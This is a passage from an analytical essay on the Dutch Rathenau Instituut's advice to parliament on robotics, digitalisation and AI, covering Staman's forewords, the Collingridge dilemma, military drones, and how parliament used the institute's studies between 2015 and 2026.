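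Staman wanted national and European politicians to take up the task, along with lawyers, scientists, philosophers and others. Above all he wanted to involve *eigenwijze burgers*, headstrong citizens who wish to keep the right to be headstrong. This fits his long-standing wish to include people without expertise. But if IT can steer behaviour as effectively as he feared, it may weaken the independence of the citizens he was counting on to resist it, so they would need legal protection as well as encouragement.

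In the Rathenau Instituut's Message to Parliament *Strijd om onze intimiteit* (2014), Van Est and Rerimassie advised the cabinet to set up a state committee on the consequences of intimate technology for basic rights, to reconsider ratifying the 1997 Biomedicine Convention and to raise the subject at European level. They also said ministries should coordinate their work. The English edition, *Struggle for our intimacy* (2014), explains that the questions affect many sectors and could otherwise become fragmented.

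The Message also recommended promoting "technological citizenship". Van Est (2016) later explained in *Technologisch burgerschap als dé democratische uitdaging van de eenentwintigste eeuw* that citizenship means claiming rights and duties democratically, laying them down and putting them into practice, and that all three were failing for technology. Technological citizenship gives Staman's headstrong citizen rights and duties to act on.

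### How early is early enough?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main obstacle to early judgement in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Staman advised judging a technology as early as possible, when it is easier to change but people know less about its effects, as participants in the nanotechnology dialogue had found.

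The South Korean information ministry expected every family to own a robot by 2020, which did not happen. People can also misjudge the effects of technology already in use. Staman wrote in 2014 that Google's data revealed a coming flu epidemic before medical experts knew of it, but in the winter of 2012 to 2013 Google's estimates of flu in the United States had been roughly double the official ones.

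Royakkers and colleagues answered this part of the dilemma well. They called the more distant forecasts guesswork, but pointed out that such forecasts already determine where research money goes. A parliament can debate that spending and its purpose without knowing when or whether the robots will arrive.

Their chapters on military robots describe a case where the debate came late. The defence ministry followed the principle "robots, unless", but had not decided politically what "unless" meant. It planned to buy four unmanned aircraft around 2015, and the authors inferred from its documents that these would probably be Reapers, which are designed for combat. The ministry wanted them for reconnaissance, and much cheaper aircraft met its requirements, but it preferred a model that could easily carry weapons later if needed.

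Marcial Hernandez, a member of parliament for the right-wing PVV and a former army officer, said in an interview for the book that the Netherlands should buy such systems first and discuss the ethics of their use afterwards. He thought that a human should always keep final responsibility, though he could imagine exceptions. But buying first settles part of the discussion, because a country that owns an aircraft built to carry weapons can arm it cheaply. The book concluded that the debate on military robots had come far too late and that only the question of autonomous ones was still open.

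Staman's case would be stronger if he had asked for repeated as well as early judgement. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that remain easy to correct. The book contains a practical proposal of this kind. Tijn van der Zant, a roboticist in Groningen, could not get insurance for experiments in public spaces, although he would be liable for any accident. Royakkers and colleagues therefore suggested a zone, modelled on one in the Japanese city of Tsukuba, where people could test robots under set rules while the government covered some of the risks. Regulators could learn from accidents there before a product spread across the country. Neither foreword contains anything as concrete, or any indication of when politicians should look at a technology again.

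### Questions without answers

The foreword is largely made up of questions and also leaves the choices open. Staman did not say whether speed limiters should be compulsory or whether the police should have armed robots, so every party could agree that these matters deserved thought and then do nothing.

The best defence is that an impartial institute should prepare decisions and let politicians make them. How much privacy people should give up for safer roads is a question of values, and Staman had argued since 2009 that research cannot settle such questions. On this view, the director opens the discussion and his researchers propose options. The researchers did take positions, in their own names and with reasons that members of parliament could examine and reject.

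Staman could have remained impartial while treating some questions as more urgent than others. The book says it was almost too late to steer military robots, but the foreword does not mention this. Some of his questions also lean towards acceptance. He asked how the country could remove legal barriers to new robotics in time, which assumes they should be removed, and how to create the conditions for public trust, without asking whether the robots would deserve it. Readers can more easily dispute an explicit recommendation, such as the ban on autonomous weapons, than an assumption inside a question.

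### How far these texts reach AI

In the two forewords, Staman wrote about machines that act on their own and show social and moral skill, which he called the engineer's ultimate dream, and about software that recognises emotions and steers behaviour. Neither foreword uses the term artificial intelligence, but his concern about influence applies to any AI system that knows a lot about its users and tries to persuade them. His questions about distance and lost skills apply whenever people hand a task to software.

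Neither the forewords nor the 2012 Message discusses the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons comes closest, but it rests on accountability, since a person must decide about life and death so that someone can answer for the result. In the book's closing chapter, armies and carmakers choose to take people out of the loop, and the risk of losing control of a car comes from hackers. The omission reflects the book's position on "strong AI", its term for the idea that engineers could build autonomous, social and moral machines within a few decades, which it presents as very doubtful. These doubts mostly concerned robots that have to move around in homes and streets, whereas much of the later progress in AI came in software without a body.

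## What parliament did with the advice, 2015 to 2026

In June 2015 the Rathenau Instituut published a study of robots and jobs that the House of Representatives had requested. Melanie Peters, Staman's successor, signed one of its two forewords. The other was by Brigitte van der Burg, chair of the House committee for social affairs and employment. Her committee wanted to know what researchers had found about technology and employment in the past, what they expected for the future, and what policy could do, for example through education.

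In *Werken aan de robotsamenleving* ("Working on the robot society"), Van Est and Kool combined a literature review, an analysis of the policy options discussed in the media, and interviews with experts. The team used the interviews to check whether it had missed relevant studies and how much weight to give those it had found.

Researchers largely agreed that computers had taken over routine mental work, so demand for mid-level workers had fallen while demand for the highly educated and the low-skilled had risen. They disagreed widely about the future. Economists had long held that when new technology destroys jobs, the savings flow back into the economy and create others within a year or two. Since 2010 this view had been losing support, even among well-known economists such as Krugman and Summers.

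The study also covered software that is not part of a robot, which the 2012 book on robots had mostly left out. Van Est and Kool described how factories from about 1910 divided manual work into simple tasks that machines could later take over, and how IT has let companies do the same with office work since about 1980. Whether a job disappears therefore depends on both what a machine can do and how an employer organises the work.

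*Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (Cramer, van Calmthout, Nentwich and colleagues, 2017), an outside review for the education ministry, describes what the House did next. All parties had members on the study's supervisory committee, and these members saw the report as jointly theirs. The House held an expert meeting on the policy options and asked the government for a response. The Social and Economic Council, which advises the government, used the report as a basis for its own advice on robots and the labour market. It helped that the House took up the subject before the ministry had written its policy.

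This account comes from the institute's self-assessment, but most of the steps are public acts that others can check. They show that the advice influenced what parliament discussed and what another adviser wrote, but not that a labour law or training budget changed. Van Est and Kool had written that their policy options needed more analysis before they could become recommendations.

### The Senate's question about digitalisation

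The Senate's request dates from Staman's time as director. In a motion of 23 September 2014, Senator Gerkens called on the government to have the institute investigate whether the country needed an advisory committee on the ethics of digitalisation.

Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017), in *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading"), answered that a committee could not solve the problem alone and might make it worse, since ministries and companies could leave difficult questions to it and wait. They had examined which organisations were dealing with which problems, and found that privacy had laws and a regulator but equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity received little attention. One of their examples was software used to decide where police patrol. More officers in a district find more offences, which the software then counts as evidence that the district needs more officers.

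Kool and colleagues proposed stronger regulators and a working group across ministries to prepare a cabinet position. They also wanted an agreement between government, companies and civil society organisations, a national dialogue, and regular debates in both chambers.

The cabinet responded formally to the report. According to the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), the report became an important basis for the national digitalisation strategy of 2018. The committee took such examples from the institute's own self-evaluation, but the cabinet's response shows that ministers had to deal with the proposals, and the strategy followed soon enough to make the connection credible.

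The case for a link with the House's Committee for Digital Affairs, set up in 2021, is weaker. EPTA reported that the House's speaker, Vera Bergkamp, said at its conference that year that members wanted a stronger grip on digitalisation. In *Valuable Voices*, Eefje Cuppen (2024) called the 2017 study an important contribution to the committee's creation, but she has directed the institute since October 2022 and has an interest in saying so.

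Kool and colleagues had asked for regular debates on digitalisation, and a standing committee is an obvious place to hold them. The study may well have helped bring the committee about, but the order of events does not prove it, because four years passed between the two and the pandemic moved much of public life online in that time.

### Two favourable evaluations

Staman led the institute for roughly the first half of the period that Cramer and colleagues examined. The reviewers spoke to the institute's board, managers and researchers, and to people from ministries, advisory councils, research organisations and the press. They also invited eight members of parliament, of whom Eppo Bruins of the ChristenUnie gave an interview and the other seven did not reply. They consulted no one from a patient, consumer or environmental organisation, according to their list, which is a serious gap because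 the institute is supposed to bring society into the debate.

The people the committee consulted praised the institute's impartiality, the quality of its work and its choice of timely subjects. The committee recommended reaching a wider public and explaining more clearly how the institute's tasks fit together. Some respondents still found the writing too academic.

The relationship with parliament had improved, partly because a researcher who had been seconded there for two years was now working half-time as a liaison officer. But Bruins thought the institute was still not very visible to members. Focus groups held by the consultancy Berenschot put its impact at 72% for policy and 33% for political debate. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the House of Representatives, the education minister listed visibility in parliament as the first point for attention.

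Cramer and colleagues also praised the institute for not making recommendations and told it to continue that way. The praise was odd, because the institute had called for an international ban on autonomous armed robots in 2012 and had just proposed five actions on digitalisation. The 2023 committee more sensibly wrote that an independent institute may take a position, as long as the position is well argued and does not serve other interests.

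That committee, chaired by Simone Buitendijk, rated the institute positively on every criterion and considered its impact beyond dispute. It noted that the institute had become more visible in both chambers, but that politicians sometimes found its recommendations too vague to turn into policy. That criticism would also fit Staman's forewords. The committee wanted the institute to speak up more in public and to study questions likely to reach the political agenda in five years.

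Both committees had close ties to the field they were judging. Michael Nentwich, a member of the first, worked at the Austrian technology assessment institute. Tsjalling Swierstra, a member of the second, had edited a book for which Staman wrote the foreword. Berenschot, which supported the second committee, had carried out a stakeholder survey for the institute in 2022, and the committee limited its own interviews because of it. People who understand technology assessment are hard to find outside the field, and the praise may be deserved, but it would be more convincing if more members of parliament had been willing to give their opinion.

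### Why influence is hard to trace

The first evaluators had no agreed criteria. According to Dialogic, the minister then asked the institute to develop an evaluation protocol with its foreign counterparts. The protocol gave the second committee a clearer framework, but the committee still concluded that nobody can trace a political decision directly to the institute's work. A decision has many causes, and the institute addresses many groups.

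Counting mentions of the institute reveals only a little about how parliament used its advice. The institute tracks how often government documents and parliamentary debates refer to it. Dialogic checked these figures for the first evaluation and found that about a fifth of the documents each year were administrative notices or only indirect references, but the upward trend remained. Even a genuine citation may mean little, because politicians choose the findings that suit them, as Staman observed in 2009. Another adviser can also pass on a finding, as happened with the robot study, and it can then affect policy without anyone naming the institute.

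Embryo research shows that a count of citations can miss a lot, because members of the House can evidently cite the Rathenau Instituut's work without changing the terms of their debate. The institute's board writes in the *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) that members often used its contributions in debates on embryo legislation. In the same period, its researchers talked with more than 600 people, at a music festival and other events, about embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. Politicians were mainly weighing the protection of the embryo against scientific progress, while citizens also cared about the purpose of the research, the conditions for it and the eventual use of the models. The institute had found a similar gap in 2008.

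The clearest policy change that the board reports for 2025 concerns radioactive waste rather than AI. After the institute's dialogue and advice on the subject, the infrastructure ministry, together with the national research council, began preparing a new policy for broad research into storage. A ministry had asked for the advice to prepare for a scheduled revision of its waste programme.

### Requests and advice in 2025

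Since 2021 the Committee for Digital Affairs has given the institute a regular point of contact in the House. In April 2025 the committee's knowledge agenda led the House's research service to organise a closed breakfast session on AI. It addressed what members need to understand about AI to weigh the values at stake in a particular field. The institute taught the session on education to members of the digital and education committees. Barbara Kathmann, a member for GroenLinks-PvdA, wrote afterwards that the impact of AI deserved a better place in decision-making. Her reaction shows that the session was welcome, but not that it changed a decision.

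The House also asked how online tracking works and how it affects privacy, autonomy and security. The institute described alternatives, such as advertising based on the content of a page instead of the visitor's behaviour. The House obtained a government response on 19 December 2025, in which State Secretary Eddie van Marum said he took the institute's concerns seriously but committed himself to very little.

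A third request concerned the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and whether someone could use them to interfere in an election. The institute reported that researchers, journalists and politicians can hardly establish whether coordinated interference has occurred without internal data from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It advised members to ask the platforms to publish their own evaluations of the election.

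Some of the institute's advice on AI was unsolicited. In an article for the Oxford Energy Forum, Rinie van Est and Irene Niet of Eindhoven University of Technology warned that AI could make electricity grid operators dependent on American or Chinese companies. They wanted regulators to demand systems that are transparent, open to public scrutiny and compatible with other suppliers' systems. In the newspaper Trouw, Linda Kool and Bo Hijstek proposed that people should be able to record whether they want to live on as a chatbot after their death, much as they do for organ donation. The institute's annual report mentions no government decision on either proposal.

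### Can a study keep up with AI?

The Senate waited more than two years for an answer to Gerkens's question, while AI developers now release new models within weeks of one another. Even a quick request can come too late. The digital committee proposed the election study on 10 September 2025 and the House's presidium recommended it two weeks later, but the institute sent its first findings after the Dutch had voted in October.

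The lines of the institute's work programme now run for six years instead of two, with a review every two years to see whether they need adjusting. The 2023 evaluators had encouraged a longer cycle because writing a new programme took so much time. They also noted that the institute tried to keep about a fifth of its plannable capacity free for outside requests and current events.

The Rathenau Instituut's best way to advise parliament quickly is through short briefings, round tables and Messages to Parliament. These draw on research it has already done, so a long study can still be useful when members suddenly need advice. The institute's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands") updated a 2021 overview and found that some of the challenges were still relevant four years later, although policy and technology had changed a great deal.

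How much the delay matters therefore depends on the question. A new model does not change who should answer for a wrong decision about a patient, or whether a school should depend on a single supplier. But an account of what AI can do may be out of date before a committee discusses it, and a briefing based on old research will repeat the error. For questions about what AI can do, the institute needs recent tests by others, and members need to know the date of the evidence. Staman wanted people to judge technology before it spread, but millions of people are often already using an AI product while the House is still formulating its question.

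### What a national parliament can reach

The election study also shows the limits of a national parliament's reach. The House could ask foreign platforms for their evaluations, but the request would not oblige them to answer. The institute depends on foreign companies too. In 2025 its board discussed Europe's reliance on large American technology companies, found that the institute's IT was also vulnerable, and decided to seek a joint solution with the KNAW.

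EU law gives more control because it can bind foreign companies that sell their systems in Europe. Van Est and Niet addressed their advice on electricity to the national regulators that apply the EU's AI Act. The institute also asked for European protection of data about people's brain activity, which consumer devices such as earbuds and headbands may soon collect. It sent this message to the House for a debate on emerging technologies, continuing the earlier work on intimate technology with a focus on a specific kind of data.

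The 2023 evaluators, however, thought the institute was rather removed from the European policy agenda. In December 2025 it organised a visit to the European Parliament for its EPTA partners, to learn more about how EU policy is made. The main topic was energy.

EPTA can spare its members some duplicated work. In 2021 the Dutch and Norwegian institutes coordinated a joint report on how 16 countries and two EU-wide institutes had used science and technology in the pandemic. EPTA's list of new projects includes German studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and of AI in the cultural and media industries. The Dutch institute can work faster by using such studies, but sharing them gives no parliament power over a developer.

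Members of parliament can press the cabinet on its position in Brussels and influence what schools, hospitals and ministries buy. The institute has recommended different purchasing choices to give alternative suppliers a chance. Such choices can limit how much Dutch public services depend on an American company's models, though they will not change how the company trains them.

### Cuppen's version of the argument

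Cuppen shares Staman's wish to involve the public early. Staman more often started from the technology, whereas Cuppen usually starts from a problem, such as climate change or the cost of healthcare, and asks how technology can help solve it in a way that takes different groups into account. She also warns that scientists, experts and policymakers largely determine what people expect of a technology, and that these expectations attract money and staff. By the time citizens give their opinion, some alternatives may already have lost their funding.

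The two directors differ most on conflict. Staman wanted institutes like his to break the impasse between arguing factions, whereas Cuppen said in her 2024 lecture that conflict is part of democracy and shows which values are at stake for whom. Her view is closer to Mouffe's. Yet Cuppen also argued that taking conflict seriously early can increase support for decisions and speed them up, so she shares Staman's hope of getting things done. A group that opposes a project altogether may not want to help it proceed.

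In *Op herontdekkingstocht* ("On a voyage of rediscovery"), Cuppen and van Est (2026) describe the institute's usual role as that of an "honest broker". The political scientist Roger Pielke uses this term for an adviser who widens the choice of policies and leaves the decision to politicians. Like Staman, they reject the idea that policy follows from facts alone, but they are more worried about governments that ignore or undermine science. They quote the Christian Democrat MP Madeleine van Toorenburg, who said in a 2012 book by Marjan Slob and Staman that too little science leads to populism and too much to alienation. They add that when politicians fail to consider the evidence properly, scientists should publicly hold them to account.

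Cuppen and van Est also say openly that the institute is not neutral about democracy. They write that its work should strengthen democratic debate and institutions, and that it would neither want nor be able to continue if the Netherlands became an illiberal democracy. Staman worried about distrust of politicians, but his columns and forewords treated democracy itself as secure. Cuppen and van Est acknowledge that the Dutch disagree about democracy's basic principles, and that some think an elected majority should prevail even when its decisions challenge the rule of law. A member of parliament who holds that view could regard the institute's commitment to democracy as a political position, and the institute will have to defend it as one.
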